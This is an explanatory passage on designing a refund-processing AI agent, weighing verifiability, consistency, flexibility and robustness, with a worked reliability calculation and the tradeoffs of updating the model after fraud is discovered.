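The properties don't always compete. A simpler design is often easier to verify and more consistent, and the refund agent could be much simpler. Ordinary code can check the delivery date, the amount and the customer's identity record, giving the same answer every time and ignoring whatever the customer writes. The language model would only have to judge whether the item is unused.

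Suppose the language model gets each of the four decisions right 99% of the time, independently, and one mistake ruins the refund. It then handles about 96% of requests correctly. If correct code takes over three of the decisions, the success rate rises to 99%. The shop can also prove that the code follows the written policy, and a fraudster can attack only one judgement instead of four. But this makes the system less flexible. A programmer has to change the code whenever the policy changes, and the code will refuse a customer whose parcel arrived late because of a flood, even if any sensible employee would make an exception.

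Testing for robustness can improve reliability too. A tester who deliberately breaks the payment tool may find a mistake in the retry code that also causes occasional failures in ordinary use. Fixing the mistake helps the agent in both situations.

Keeping the same version of the model helps with verification and consistency but can harm robustness. If a fraudster discovers a new trick halfway through the shop's month of testing, the shop can either install an update that blocks the trick and lose much of its evidence, or keep the old version and go on paying for worn coats. The more of the decision the shop has moved into ordinary code, the less evidence an update to the language model can invalidate. For example, the proof about the payment limit remains valid after the update, so the shop can install the new version at once and still know the most that a wrong decision could cost.
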